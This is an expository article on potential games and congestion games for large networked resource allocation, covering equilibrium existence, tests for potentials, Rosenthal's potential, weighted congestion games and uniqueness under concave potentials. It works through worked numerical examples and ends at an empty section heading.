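# Potential games and mean-field games in large networked resource allocation: equilibrium, convergence and scaling

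## What is a resource-allocation game, and why are many agents a difficulty?

A resource-allocation game is a mathematical model in which agents choose among shared resources for their own benefit, and the value of a resource to one agent depends on who else uses it. Drivers share roads, programs share processors, and phones share radio spectrum, usually with nobody in charge. Engineers and economists use these models to predict where a system without central control will settle and to design rules that lead to an acceptable outcome. With a handful of agents, they can predict the outcome by listing the cases. With hundreds or millions, there are too many cases to list, so they need a model with more structure, such as a potential game or a mean-field game.

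A resource-allocation game consists of a set of agents, the options open to each, and a payoff for each agent that depends on everyone's choices. A profile is a list of choices, one per agent. Agents want high payoffs, so a delay or a cost counts as a negative payoff. For example, a user who waits three seconds has a payoff of −3.

Shared servers are a typical case. Li and Ma (2026), in *The Fixed-Server Locality Gap of Count–Load Assignment Games*, study clients such as drones that send their computations to servers on the ground. Each client has a workload and a set of servers it can reach. Its cost at a server rises with the number of other clients there and with their total workload.

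On a road network, an option is a whole route. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) consider drivers who each pick a route from an origin to a destination. The time a driver takes to cross a link is proportional to the number of drivers using it, and the driver's delay is the sum of these times over the route. This is a congestion game, a game in which agents choose sets of resources and each resource's payoff depends on how many agents use it.

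Radio channels add distance. Two transmitters on one channel disturb each other only if they are close enough, so Didi and Cohen (2025), in *Distributed Learning in Markovian Restless Bandits over Interference Graphs*, represent radio cells as points in a graph. Neighbouring cells that pick the same channel collide and get a rate of zero, while cells further apart can reuse it freely. (Didi and Cohen look for a stable matching, a settled outcome that relies on a priority order for each channel, and not for the equilibrium defined next.)

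### Equilibrium and best response

A Nash equilibrium is a choice for every agent such that none gains by changing its own choice alone. Write uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for the payoff of agent i when it chooses aᵢ and the others choose a₋ᵢ. The profile a is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative bᵢ.

A best response is a choice that gives an agent its highest payoff given the others' current choices. At a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best response. The equilibrium only rules out gains from one agent changing its choice alone, so two drivers may be at equilibrium even if both would gain by swapping routes.

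Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many agents and options has an equilibrium if agents may randomise. Without randomisation, a game may have no equilibrium. For example, when a transmitter and a jammer each choose one of two channels, the jammer wants to be on the transmitter's channel and the transmitter wants to be on the other one, so one of them always wants to switch. An equilibrium in which nobody randomises is called a pure equilibrium. It is the natural kind to look for when agents choose a server or a road, but its existence requires a separate proof.

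An approximate Nash equilibrium is often good enough. In such an equilibrium, also called an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than epsilon by changing only its own strategy. Epsilon has the same units as the payoff, so a value of 0.01 is negligible if delays last whole seconds but large if they last hundredths of a second.

### Two servers

Suppose N users each pick server A or server B. The delay on A is the share of users on A. The delay on B is 1/2 plus the share on B, as if B stood further away. With N = 4 there are only five possible head counts:

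| Users on A | Delay on A | Delay on B | Largest gain from switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (empty) | 3/2 | 5/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 5/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | none |
| 4 | 1 | (empty) | 1/4 |

Three users on A and one on B is an equilibrium, and everyone waits 3/4. If a user on A moves to B, then B has two users and a delay of 1/2 + 2/4 = 1. If the user on B moves to A, all four are on A and the delay there is also 1. A user deciding whether to switch has to count itself at the new server, because the current delays are equal and don't show that either move would add 1/4 to its delay.

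No other row is an equilibrium. With two users on each server, a user on B waits 1 but would wait 3/4 after switching to A. That profile and the one with everybody on A are approximate equilibria only if epsilon is at least 1/4.

The same comparison for general N shows that a split is an equilibrium exactly when the number of users on A is within 1/2 of 3N/4. For N = 100, that means 75 users. With 76 on A, a user there waits 0.76 and would wait 0.75 after switching to B. Switching saves only 0.01, so the split is an approximate equilibrium with epsilon = 0.01.

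The head start of 1/2 is what makes the split lopsided. Gaspard and Leonard (2026), in *A Framework for Exploring Social Interactions in Multiagent Decision-Making for Two-Queue Systems*, treat two queues with identical costs and show by the same kind of deviation argument that a split is an equilibrium if and only if the two lengths differ by at most one. (The "only if" half needs costs that strictly rise with length. If an extra person in the queue cost nothing, any split would do.)

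### The number of profiles

The table had five rows because it recorded only how many of the four users chose A. Recording which users chose A would take 2^4 = 16 rows, or 2^N for N users. For N = 100, that is about 1.3 × 10^30 profiles, compared with 101 possible counts on A. About 2.4 × 10^23 of these profiles put exactly 75 users on A, and all of them are Nash equilibria that reduce to a single equilibrium when only the count is recorded.

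After working through a simplified poker game for three players, Nash remarked that the mathematical work grows quickly with the complexity of the game and that larger cases might need approximate computation. With many agents, even writing a game down becomes impossible, because a general game with N agents and s options each needs N·s^N payoff numbers (*Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, 2007). In an anonymous game, an agent's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how many others choose each option, which reduces the count to the order of N^(s+1) for fixed s. *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example with five agents and three actions. One agent's payoff table has 3^5 = 243 entries if it records which agent chose which action. It has 45 if it records only how many others chose each action, since four others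 can divide over three actions in 15 ways and the agent has three actions of its own.

However, counting works best with few options, since 100 users and ten servers still allow about 4.3 × 10^12 different head counts. It also requires interchangeable users, and Li and Ma's clients are not interchangeable because a server with three heavy jobs differs from one with three light jobs. A few types of user are manageable because each type can be counted separately. For example, 50 heavy and 50 light users on two servers give 51 × 51 = 2,601 cases. The saving disappears as the number of types approaches the number of users.

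Other kinds of structure can also shrink the list of joint actions. *Scaling Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibrium Computation for Exclusive Resource-Assignment Games* (Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies a coordinator who recommends departure corridors to n independently run air-taxi ports. If each port may occupy any subset of r corridors, there are 2^(nr) joint actions. If the coordinator only considers giving each corridor to exactly one port, there are n^r. With ten ports and three corridors, this reduces the number from roughly a billion to a thousand. In the paper's experiments, the restriction cut median computation time by 99.81% with equivalent coordination. Computation still grows exponentially with the number of corridors, so the restriction helps when there are many agents and few resources.

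### What "scaling" can refer to

A claim that a method "scales" to many agents can refer to the computation needed to find an equilibrium, the time agents need to reach one by adjusting their strategies, or the messages they exchange while doing so. One of these may grow linearly, meaning in proportion to the number of agents N, even when another does not.

Computation here means finding an equilibrium given a full description of the game. In the two-server example, this takes one line of arithmetic for any N. But a game with a short description can still be hard to solve. A road game with linear delays is described by a map, one coefficient per link, and an origin and destination per driver. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game is CLS-complete, even when drivers may randomise. CLS, for "continuous local search", is a class of search problems for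 which nobody knows a fast general method, and "complete" means as hard as any problem in the class. This is strong evidence that no algorithm can solve every such road game in time polynomial in the size of its description, though large families of games may still be easy.

The agents themselves may take a long time to reach equilibrium. If all 100 users start on server B and move one at a time whenever a move helps, they reach equilibrium after exactly 75 moves, but other games are much slower. Li and Ma guarantee that their clients stop after finitely many improving switches, but give no polynomial bound on how many. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, note that one-at-a-time best responses can take exponentially many steps to reach an exact equilibrium, even in games with a potential function, whereas reaching an approximate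 one takes on the order of N/epsilon steps. The time taken also depends on how many agents can move at once. A hundred agents who can each revise once a second may complete 100 steps in that second, or only one if they must take turns.

Communication becomes the bottleneck when each agent knows only its own payoffs. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that, even with unlimited computing power, N agents with two options each may then have to exchange a number of bits that grows at least like 2^(c√N), for some constant c > 0, to agree on an exact equilibrium. The bound also limits how fast agents can reach equilibrium by adjusting to one another without knowing each other's payoffs, because the number of steps they need matches the number of bits up to a logarithmic factor.

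Accepting a small error does not remove the obstacle in general. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016), by the same two researchers, gives a lower bound on communication that is exponential in N for two-option games, even when a small fixed epsilon is allowed. By comparison, N/epsilon steps suffice in games with a potential, which shows how much the right structure can help. The two-server game needs even less, because each user can work out its best response from a public display of the number of users on A.

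### Two things called a network

In some games the resources, such as roads or data links, form the network. Each agent picks a path, and two agents affect each other if their paths share a link, however far apart they start. In other games the agents form the network, and a line between two agents means that they interact. Anagnostides and colleagues study both kinds in one paper. Besides road games, they study network coordination games, in which each player is a node in a graph and plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour. Road games and network coordination games are both CLS-complete, but a result about "network games" usually concerns only one of the two kinds.

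When the nodes of a network are agents, a link can mean that one agent affects another or that one receives information from another. *Congestion Games on Weighted Directed Graphs, with Applications to Spectrum Sharing* (Southwell, Huang and Shou, 2012) uses links in the first sense. Each arrow has a weight for the interference that one radio user causes another, and a user's congestion is the sum of the weights from others on its channel. In the paper's example, one player receives 4 units of interference from one neighbour, 3 from a second, and none from a third, which is on a different channel. Interference need not be equal in both directions, since a strong transmitter can drown out a weak one while receiving little interference from it.

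A sparse graph like this also shortens the description of the game. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) gives the example of landowners along both sides of a road who each choose among three kinds of building. Each owner's payoff depends only on their own building and those next door and opposite, so their payoff table has at most 3^4 = 81 entries, however long the road is. If the payoff depended on every plot, each owner's table would need about 3.5 billion entries for a road with 20 plots.

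Collins, Hill and Brown (2026), in *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games*, use the second sense. Their agents are vehicles that each choose one task, and a task's value counts once however many vehicles cover it. An arrow from one vehicle to another means that the first reports its choice to the second. Suppose two drones can each do a task worth 3 or a task worth 2. If neither reports to the other, both choose the task worth 3, and the team's total value is 3. With a single arrow, the drone that receives the report chooses the task worth 2 instead, and the total is 5. Agents can therefore affect each other without communicating, and in a large system the two graphs may be very different.

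### Two ways to make the problem smaller

In a potential game, a single function of all the agents' choices, called the potential, captures each agent's incentive to change its choice. Any switch that benefits the agent making it raises the potential, even when agents' interests conflict. One can therefore look for equilibria at points where no agent can raise the potential by switching alone.

A mean-field game replaces the other agents with their distribution, so each agent responds to a few proportions instead of N − 1 individuals. A distribution is an equilibrium if the agents' responses to it reproduce it. For the two servers, the equilibrium has three quarters of the users on A and one quarter on B.

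## What is a potential game, and how can one recognise it?

A potential game is a game that has a potential, which is a single function of all agents' choices. When any one agent changes its choice and the others keep theirs, the potential changes by the same amount as that agent's payoff. Robert Rosenthal used such a function in 1973 to prove that congestion games always have a pure equilibrium. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named potential games and developed their general theory in a 1996 paper, where they also defined several weaker kinds of potential.

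In symbols, P is a potential if

uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = P(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, any two of its options aᵢ and bᵢ, and any choices a₋ᵢ of the others. The payoff functions on the left differ from agent to agent, but the P on the right is always the same.

Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, illustrates the definition with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each cell below lists Row's payoff, Column's payoff and the potential:

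| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 5, 5; potential 0 | 0, 6; potential 1 |
| Row defects | 6, 0; potential 1 | 1, 1; potential 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff whatever the other does, the potential is the number of defectors. It is highest when both defect, although both would be better off cooperating. A potential measures what agents can gain by acting alone, which may have little to do with how well off they are.

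Sandholm (2009) restates this condition in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*. A game has a potential exactly when each agent's payoff is the sum of the potential P, which is the same for all agents, and a term that depends only on the others' choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row's payoff is the potential plus 5 if Column cooperates, and the potential minus 1 if Column defects. Row cannot influence this added term, so it does not affect Row's decision.

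### Weaker kinds of potential

The potential defined above is also known as an exact potential. The weaker kinds relax the equation. Write Δuᵢ for the payoff change of an agent that deviates alone and ΔP for the change in the function:

| Kind of potential | What must hold for every lone deviation |
|---|---|
| Exact | Δuᵢ = ΔP |
| Weighted | Δuᵢ = wᵢ ΔP, with a fixed wᵢ > 0 for each agent |
| Ordinal | Δuᵢ > 0 exactly when ΔP > 0 |
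| Generalised ordinal | ΔP > 0 whenever Δuᵢ > 0 |

Weights allow agents to measure payoffs in different units. If one user counts delay in seconds and another in minutes, dividing each user's payoff by that user's weight turns a weighted potential into an exact one.

An ordinal potential has to match only the direction of a lone deviator's change in payoff, not its size. Yildiz changes one number in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that Column gets 2 instead of 1 when both defect. Column now gains 2 by defecting against a defector but only 1 by defecting against a cooperator. The number of defectors is still an ordinal potential, because it rises exactly when a lone deviator gains, but its increase of 1 no longer always equals the gain.

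A generalised ordinal potential may also rise when the deviator is indifferent, so its maxima may not include every equilibrium. Voorneveld (1996), in *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games*, gives the example of a game in which every payoff is zero. Every profile is then an equilibrium and any function is a generalised ordinal potential, but only a few profiles may maximise that function.

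### From a potential to an equilibrium

Any profile that maximises P is a Nash equilibrium, because if an agent could gain by changing its choice alone, that change would raise P above its maximum. A finite game has finitely many profiles, so P has a maximum, and every finite potential game therefore has a pure equilibrium. The argument requires only that a deviating agent's gain implies a rise in P, so it works for all four kinds of potential.

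The same fact shows that agents who switch one at a time, each only when it gains, must eventually stop. P rises with every switch, so no profile can occur twice, and there are only finitely many profiles. The agents can stop only at a profile where none of them can gain by switching, which is an equilibrium. Monderer and Shapley called this the finite improvement property. The property gives no useful limit on the number of switches.

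The finite improvement property also guarantees a generalised ordinal potential. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, constructs one by counting, for each profile, the profiles from which improving switches can lead to it. If an improving switch leads from a to b, every profile that leads to a also leads to b. In addition, a itself is counted for b but not for a, because there are no cycles, so the count for b is higher.

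According to *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026), a finite game has an ordinal potential if and only if it has no weak improvement cycle. Such a cycle is a closed sequence of deviations, by one agent at a time, in which no deviator loses and at least one gains. Suppose three deviators gain and a fourth, who is indifferent, returns the game to where it started. An ordinal potential would have to rise three times, stay level once and end at its original value, which is impossible. Improving switches may still always end in such a game, because the indifferent agent gains nothing by completing the cycle.

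An equilibrium need not maximise the potential, because it only has to resist changes by one agent at a time. In another of Yildiz's examples, two investors each decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not, and staying out pays 0. Take θ = 1/4. The potential is 1/4 if both invest, 0 if only one does, and 3/4 if neither does. Both investing is an equilibrium, since either would lose 1/4 by pulling out alone. Both staying out is also an equilibrium and maximises the potential, but it gives each investor 0 instead of 1/4. When choices are continuous, concavity of the potential, the next section's subject, can rule out multiple local maxima like these.

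With infinitely many options, P may have no maximum. In an example that Voorneveld takes from Norde and Tijs, two players each name a positive whole number, and each one's payoff is its own number minus the other's. The sum of the two numbers is an exact potential, but each player can always gain by naming a larger number. There is no upper limit to the gain, so the game has no approximate equilibrium either. (The payoffs also always sum to zero, so complete opposition of interests is compatible with an exact potential.)

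If each agent instead chooses from a closed, bounded interval and payoffs are continuous, an exact potential is also continuous and therefore has a maximum. An ordinal potential may have no maximum. Voorneveld constructs a two-player game with continuous payoffs on such intervals that has ordinal potentials, none of which has a maximum. The game still has an equilibrium, where both players choose 0, but its existence cannot be proved by maximising a potential.

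### Testing for an exact potential

Monderer and Shapley proved that a finite game has an exact potential if and only if the payoff changes sum to zero around every cycle of the following kind. Two agents take turns switching between two options each, while everyone else's choices stay fixed, and after four steps both are back where they began. The payoff change counted at each step is that of the agent who moves.

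In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players start out cooperating and then switch in turn, Row gains 1 by defecting, Column gains 1 by defecting, Row loses 1 by returning to cooperation, and Column loses 1 by doing the same. These changes sum to zero. In Yildiz's modified version, Column gains 2 by defecting, so the sum is 1 and no exact potential exists. Weighting the players' changes doesn't help, because Row's add up to 0 and Column's to 1, so no positive weights make the total zero.

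Luckraz (2026), in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, restates the test as the requirement that when two agents move in turn, the sum of their gains does not depend on who moves first. This version also suggests a way to construct P. One assigns the value 0 to a starting profile, reaches every other profile through deviations by one agent at a time, and adds up the deviators' gains along the way. Two routes to the same profile may pass through different profiles, but one can turn either route into the other by repeatedly swapping neighbouring moves of different agents. No swap changes the total, so the value of P does not depend on the route. Only the starting value is arbitrary, so any two exact potentials of a game differ by a constant.

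*On Potential Equations of Finite Games* (2015) notes that, since each cycle involves two agents, it is enough to check the two-agent games that remain after fixing everyone else's choices. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) reports that every two-agent, two-option game with interchangeable roles has a potential. With n options, such a symmetric game must satisfy (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent equations to have a potential, or one equation for three options and 36 for ten. Rock-paper-scissors has three options and violates its one equation.

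Larger games must satisfy many more conditions to have a potential. With ten agents and ten options each, a game has 100 billion payoff numbers, and about 80 billion independent equations must hold among them, by a count that Sandholm credits to Monderer and Shapley. Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never satisfy these equations. Checking is also slow. Sandholm cites a result by Hino that, for N agents with s options each, it is enough to check the cycles between neighbouring options in a numbered list, but there are still N(N − 1)/2 × s^(N−2) × (s − 1)² of them, or about 1.6 × 10^33 for 100 users and two servers.

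Agents who each know only their own payoffs can test whether a game has an exact potential with little communication. *The Communication Complexity of Local Search* (Babichenko, Dobzinski and Nisan, 2018) gives a randomised procedure for this that uses a number of bits polynomial in the number of agents, if each has a fixed number of options. Finding a pure equilibrium in such a game can still take exponentially many bits. Ordinal potential games are hard even to recognise, since Hart and Mansour showed in 2010 that agents with four options each may need exponentially many bits to tell one from a game with no pure equilibrium.

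Calculus provides a shorter test when agents choose amounts, such as a transmission power or a data rate, from intervals and payoffs are twice continuously differentiable. If P is an exact potential, then ∂uᵢ/∂aᵢ = ∂P/∂aᵢ for every agent. Differentiating by aⱼ, and using the fact that the order of differentiation does not matter for P, gives

∂²uᵢ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ = ∂²uⱼ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ for every pair of agents i and j.

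Monderer and Shapley showed that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. The condition requires that an increase in j's choice change i's marginal payoff exactly as much as an increase in i's choice changes j's. They knew of no comparably useful test for ordinal potentials.

Suppose, for instance, that two users send data at rates x₁ and x₂ over one link. User 1 gets a benefit B₁(x₁) minus a delay cost x₁(x₁ + x₂), and user 2 gets B₂(x₂) minus x₂(x₁ + x₂). Both cross-derivatives are −1, so the game has a potential, B₁(x₁) + B₂(x₂) − x₁² − x₂² − x₁x₂. The total payoff contains −2x₁x₂ instead of −x₁x₂, because the delay term −x₁x₂ appears in both users' payoffs.

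### Rosenthal's potential for congestion games

In practice, people usually recognise a potential game by its form, and the most useful form is the congestion game. Let Sᵣ(k) be the payoff that resource r gives each of its users when there are k of them, and let nᵣ be the number of agents using r in a given profile. Rosenthal's potential is

P = Σᵣ [Sᵣ(1) + Sᵣ(2) + … + Sᵣ(nᵣ)].

To see why P is a potential, imagine that the resources start out empty and the agents arrive one at a time, each adding to P the payoff it receives on arrival. The final total depends only on how many agents use each resource, so the order of arrival does not matter and any agent can be treated as the last. The last agent adds its actual payoff, since everyone else is already there. If it chooses differently, the others' contributions stay the same, so P changes by the change in its payoff. The same argument applies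 to a driver who chooses a whole route, since the driver's payoff is a sum over the links of the route.

In the two-server example with N = 4, a server-A user has a payoff of −k/4 when k users are on A, and a server-B user has a payoff of −(1/2 + k/4) when k users are on B. With one user on A and three on B, the potential is −1/4 − (3/4 + 1 + 5/4) = −3.25. The full list is:

| Users on A | Potential | Total delay of all users |
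|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.5 | 6 |
| 1 | −3.25 | 4 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | −2.25 | 3 |
| 4 | −2.5 | 4 |

The potential is highest with three users on A, which is the equilibrium. When A is empty, a user who moves there from B raises the potential by 1.25, which is also the delay the user saves. The next two moves raise it by 0.75 and 0.25, and a fourth would lower it by 0.25. The last column shows that the potential does not measure total welfare. Total delay is the same with two users on A as with three, but only three is an equilibrium.

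Monderer and Shapley also proved a converse, that every finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game. This means that one can match each agent's options with sets of resources so that all payoffs stay the same. One construction starts from Sandholm's split of each payoff into P and a term that depends only on the other agents' choices. To reproduce P, it creates one resource for every profile of the original game, and choosing an option means using all the resources whose profiles contain it. Each resource yields its profile's value of P if all N agents use it, and nothing otherwise. All N agents always share exactly one resource, the one for the profile they are playing. A second set of resources, each of which yields a payoff only when a single agent uses it, can supply the remaining terms.

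As a result, any theorem that holds for all finite congestion games, whatever their payoff functions, holds for all finite exact potential games. But the resources in this construction need not correspond to anything that agents share, and those in the main batch yield a payoff only when every agent uses them, which is the opposite of congestion. Theorems that assume payoffs fall as more agents use a resource therefore don't carry over. The construction also needs a great many resources. For 100 agents with two options each, the first batch alone has 2^100, so the equivalence does not provide a short description of the game or a fast way to find an equilibrium.

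### When agents slow each other down unequally

Rosenthal's argument works only if every agent adds the same amount of congestion to a resource it uses. Suppose a light job of size 1 and a heavy job of size 2 each choose server A or B, and the delay on a server equals the total size of the jobs there. When they share a server, both wait 3. When they are apart, the light job waits 1 and the heavy job waits 2. Sharing therefore adds 2 units to the light job's delay but only 1 to the heavy job's.

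Both jobs start on A and take turns moving. The light job moves to B and gains 2, the heavy job follows and loses 1, the light job returns to A and gains 2, and the heavy job follows and loses 1. These changes in payoff sum to 2, so the game has no exact potential. It does have a weighted potential, because multiplying the heavy job's payoff by its size turns each loss of 1 into a loss of 2 and makes the sum zero.

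This repair depends on the shape of the delay function. Suppose delay equals the square of the load. On an otherwise empty server, the heavy job adds 9 − 1 = 8 to the light job's delay, and the light job adds 9 − 4 = 5 to the heavy job's. If the server already carries another job of size 1, these increases become 16 − 4 = 12 and 16 − 9 = 7. Now suppose that B carries this extra job and A does not, and that the light and heavy jobs each also have a private server. A four-step cycle in which both jobs switch between A and their private servers balances only if the weights of the light and heavy jobs are in the ratio 8 to 5. The same cycle with B in place of A requires a ratio of 12 to 7, so this game has no weighted potential.

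*Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games* (Harks, Klimm and Möhring, 2011) identifies which delay functions guarantee a potential, whatever the agents' sizes and available sets of resources. In its model, each agent's cost is multiplied by the agent's size. If delays stay bounded over any bounded range of loads away from zero, only affine delay functions (a constant plus a multiple of the load) guarantee an exact potential. Among continuous functions, a weighted potential is guaranteed only if all delays are affine, or if all are exponential with the same growth rate in the exponent.

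These results concern guarantees for whole classes of games, so a particular game may still have a potential with other delays. Harks and colleagues construct a delay function for three jobs of sizes 1, 2 and 5 that rises to 10 at a load of 3, falls to 8 at a load of 5 and equals 10 from a load of 6 onwards. Every game with these jobs and this function has an exact potential, because the function lies on a straight line wherever the test compares its values.

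A game without an exact or weighted potential can still have a generalised ordinal potential. Milchtaich shows that if each job uses a single server, and all jobs on a server experience the same delay, improving switches still end when job sizes differ. Such a game therefore has a generalised ordinal potential, even with squared delays. This is not guaranteed when agents choose sets of resources, such as routes. Harks and colleagues cite two-player games with unequal sizes that have no pure equilibrium, and so no potential of any kind.

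Differences in taste can also prevent a game from having a potential, even if all agents add equally to congestion. In another of Milchtaich's examples, users X and Y choose among three servers. X likes server 1 best if alone there, then server 2, then server 3, and likes sharing server 1 least. Y has the same ranking with servers 1 and 2 swapped. Suppose X starts on 3 and Y on 2. X joins Y on 2, Y leaves for 3, X moves to 1, Y joins X on 1, X leaves for 3, and Y goes back to 2. Each switch benefits the user who makes it, yet the pair ends where it started, so the game has no potential. It still has two pure equilibria, one with X on 1 and Y on 2 and the other with the places reversed. Milchtaich proves that a pure equilibrium always exists in games of this type, where each agent picks one resource and crowding never helps. If agents differ in both taste and size, a game with only three agents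 and three resources can have no pure equilibrium.

Weights may fail to correct for unequal influence when it forms a cycle. In a version of the data-rate example with three transmitters, transmitter 2 disturbs transmitter 1 twice as much as 1 disturbs 2, 3 disturbs 2 twice as much as 2 disturbs 3, and 1 disturbs 3 twice as much as 3 disturbs 1. Weights could balance any one pair, but balancing all three would require the weight of 1 to be twice that of 2, the weight of 2 to be twice that of 3, and the weight of 3 to be twice that of 1. No positive numbers satisfy all three conditions.

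Games with very large populations can also lack a potential. Dupont, Petit and Séguret (2026), in *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players*, study a population so large that no single member affects the congestion. If only the number of users at each resource matters, the game has an exact potential in which integrals replace Rosenthal's sums. If users contribute unequally to a single total, such as the energy drawn at a charging station, the game no longer has an exact potential, but rescaling each user's costs by that user's contribution gives it a weighted one. If costs depend on two or more independent totals, in general no rescaling works. Dupont and colleagues still prove that an equilibrium exists under continuity conditions, using a fixed-point argument instead of a potential.

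## When does a concave potential guarantee a single equilibrium?

A game with an exact potential has an equilibrium if payoffs are continuous and choice sets are closed and bounded, even without concavity. Concavity helps rule out other equilibria, where the potential may be well below its maximum.

Suppose two agents choose numbers x and y between −1 and 1, and each receives xy. The potential is then also xy. This game has three equilibria: both agents choose 1, both choose −1, or both choose 0. The last is an equilibrium because when one agent chooses 0, the other receives 0 whatever it chooses.

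A function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points, and strictly concave if it lies above that line everywhere between the points. In this example each agent's payoff is linear, and therefore concave, in its own choice, yet there are three equilibria. To exclude them, the potential would have to be concave in both choices together. It isn't, because along the straight line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) it falls from 1 to 0 and then rises back to 1.

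### Why every equilibrium is a maximum

Let the potential P be concave and smooth, which here means that it has continuous first derivatives. Let each agent have a convex set of options, meaning one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and let this set not depend on what the others do. Take an equilibrium x* and any other profile y. Agent i cannot gain by moving a little way from xᵢ* towards yᵢ, so its payoff has no upward slope in that direction:

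∇ᵢuᵢ(x*)·(yᵢ − xᵢ*) ≤ 0,

where ∇ᵢ stands for the derivatives with respect to agent i's own choice. These derivatives are the same for uᵢ and P, so adding the inequalities for all agents gives

∇P(x*)·(y − x*) ≤ 0.

The potential therefore has no upward slope even when all agents move towards y at once. A concave function never rises above its tangents, so

P(y) ≤ P(x*) + ∇P(x*)·(y − x*) ≤ P(x*).

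Since y could be any profile, x* maximises P. If P is strictly concave, it has at most one maximiser, because the midpoint between two maximisers would have a higher potential than either.

A game with at most one equilibrium may have none. For example, the potential −e^(−x) − e^(−y) is strictly concave, but if x and y can be any positive numbers, it keeps rising as they grow, so the game has no equilibrium. Closed and bounded choice sets rule this out.

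A game whose potential is concave but not strictly concave can have many equilibria, all with the same potential. For example, suppose two generators produce x and y units of power, each between 0 and 1, and both receive −(x + y − 1)², a penalty for missing a demand of 1. The equilibria are all the pairs of outputs that add up to 1, so the total is determined but each generator's share is not.

### The linear Cournot game

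In a Cournot game, each agent decides how much to supply to a market, and the price falls as the total supply rises. The same formulas describe users sharing a resource whose value per unit falls as the total load grows.

Let N agents supply amounts xᵢ ≥ 0, up to some high limit, with total Q. The price is a − bQ and each unit costs c to produce, with a > c and b > 0. Agent i's payoff is xᵢ(a − bQ) − cxᵢ, and a potential is

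P = (a − c)Q − b Σᵢ xᵢ² − b Σᵢ﹤ⱼ xᵢxⱼ.

Differentiating either function with respect to xᵢ gives a − c − bxᵢ − bQ. The Hessian of P, its matrix of second derivatives, has −2b on the diagonal and −b everywhere else, so it equals −b(I + J), where I is the identity matrix and J is the matrix of all ones.

The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how sharply P curves in different directions. If all agents change their output by the same amount, J multiplies the change by N, so the eigenvalue is −b(N + 1). If the changes add up to zero, J maps them to zero, so the eigenvalue is −b. All eigenvalues are negative, so P is strictly concave and the game has exactly one equilibrium for any number of agents. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that each agent supplies (a − c)/(b(N + 1)) at this equilibrium.

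### Correlated equilibria

Uniqueness extends to correlated equilibria. Suppose a coordinator draws a profile at random from a known distribution and privately tells each agent its part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by departing from a recommendation it receives while the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, including those in which agents randomise independently, but a game with one Nash equilibrium may have many correlated equilibria.

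Abraham Neyman proved in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997) that if choice sets are convex, payoffs are bounded and the potential is smooth and concave, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of profiles that maximise the potential. If the choice sets are also compact (closed and bounded) and the potential is strictly concave, there is only one correlated equilibrium, and it puts all its weight on the single maximiser.

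In *Correlated equilibrium and concave games*, Ui (2008) proves that if a concave potential P has a maximiser x*, every correlated equilibrium recommends maximisers of P with probability one. Suppose a distribution sometimes recommends profiles below the maximum, and each agent considers moving a small fraction of the way from its recommended choice to its part of x*. At a recommended profile x, the rates at which the agents would gain by each moving alone add up to ∇P(x)·(x* − x), which is at least P(x*) − P(x) because P is concave. This sum is positive on average over the distribution, so at least one agent gains on average by moving, and the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

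Neyman's theorem does not cover coarse correlated equilibria, in which agents must decide whether to follow the coordinator before they hear their recommendations. This condition is weaker than the one for correlated equilibria, so more distributions over actions qualify. *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (2014) identifies two-player games with concave potentials in which a coarse correlated equilibrium gives higher payoffs than the Nash equilibrium, and applies the result to Cournot competition between two firms.

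For example, let the price be 14 − Q, and let producing x units cost 4x − x²/4 for x up to 8, so the cost per unit falls as output rises. The Hessian of the potential has eigenvalues −1/2 and −5/2, and in the only Nash equilibrium each firm produces 4 and earns 12. Suppose the coordinator tosses a coin to decide which firm produces 8 and which produces nothing. The active firm earns 32, so each earns 16 on average. A firm that opts out before the toss expects its rival to produce 4 on average and can expect to earn at most 12, so both firms accept. The arrangement is not a correlated equilibrium, because a firm told to produce nothing would do better by producing 4/3.

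Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, review known results, including that even the coarse correlated equilibrium is unique in linear Cournot games where each additional unit costs more than the last. They also note that some learning rules lead agents only to coarse correlated equilibria, so a unique Nash equilibrium may not be enough to predict where such agents end up.

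### Uniqueness without a potential

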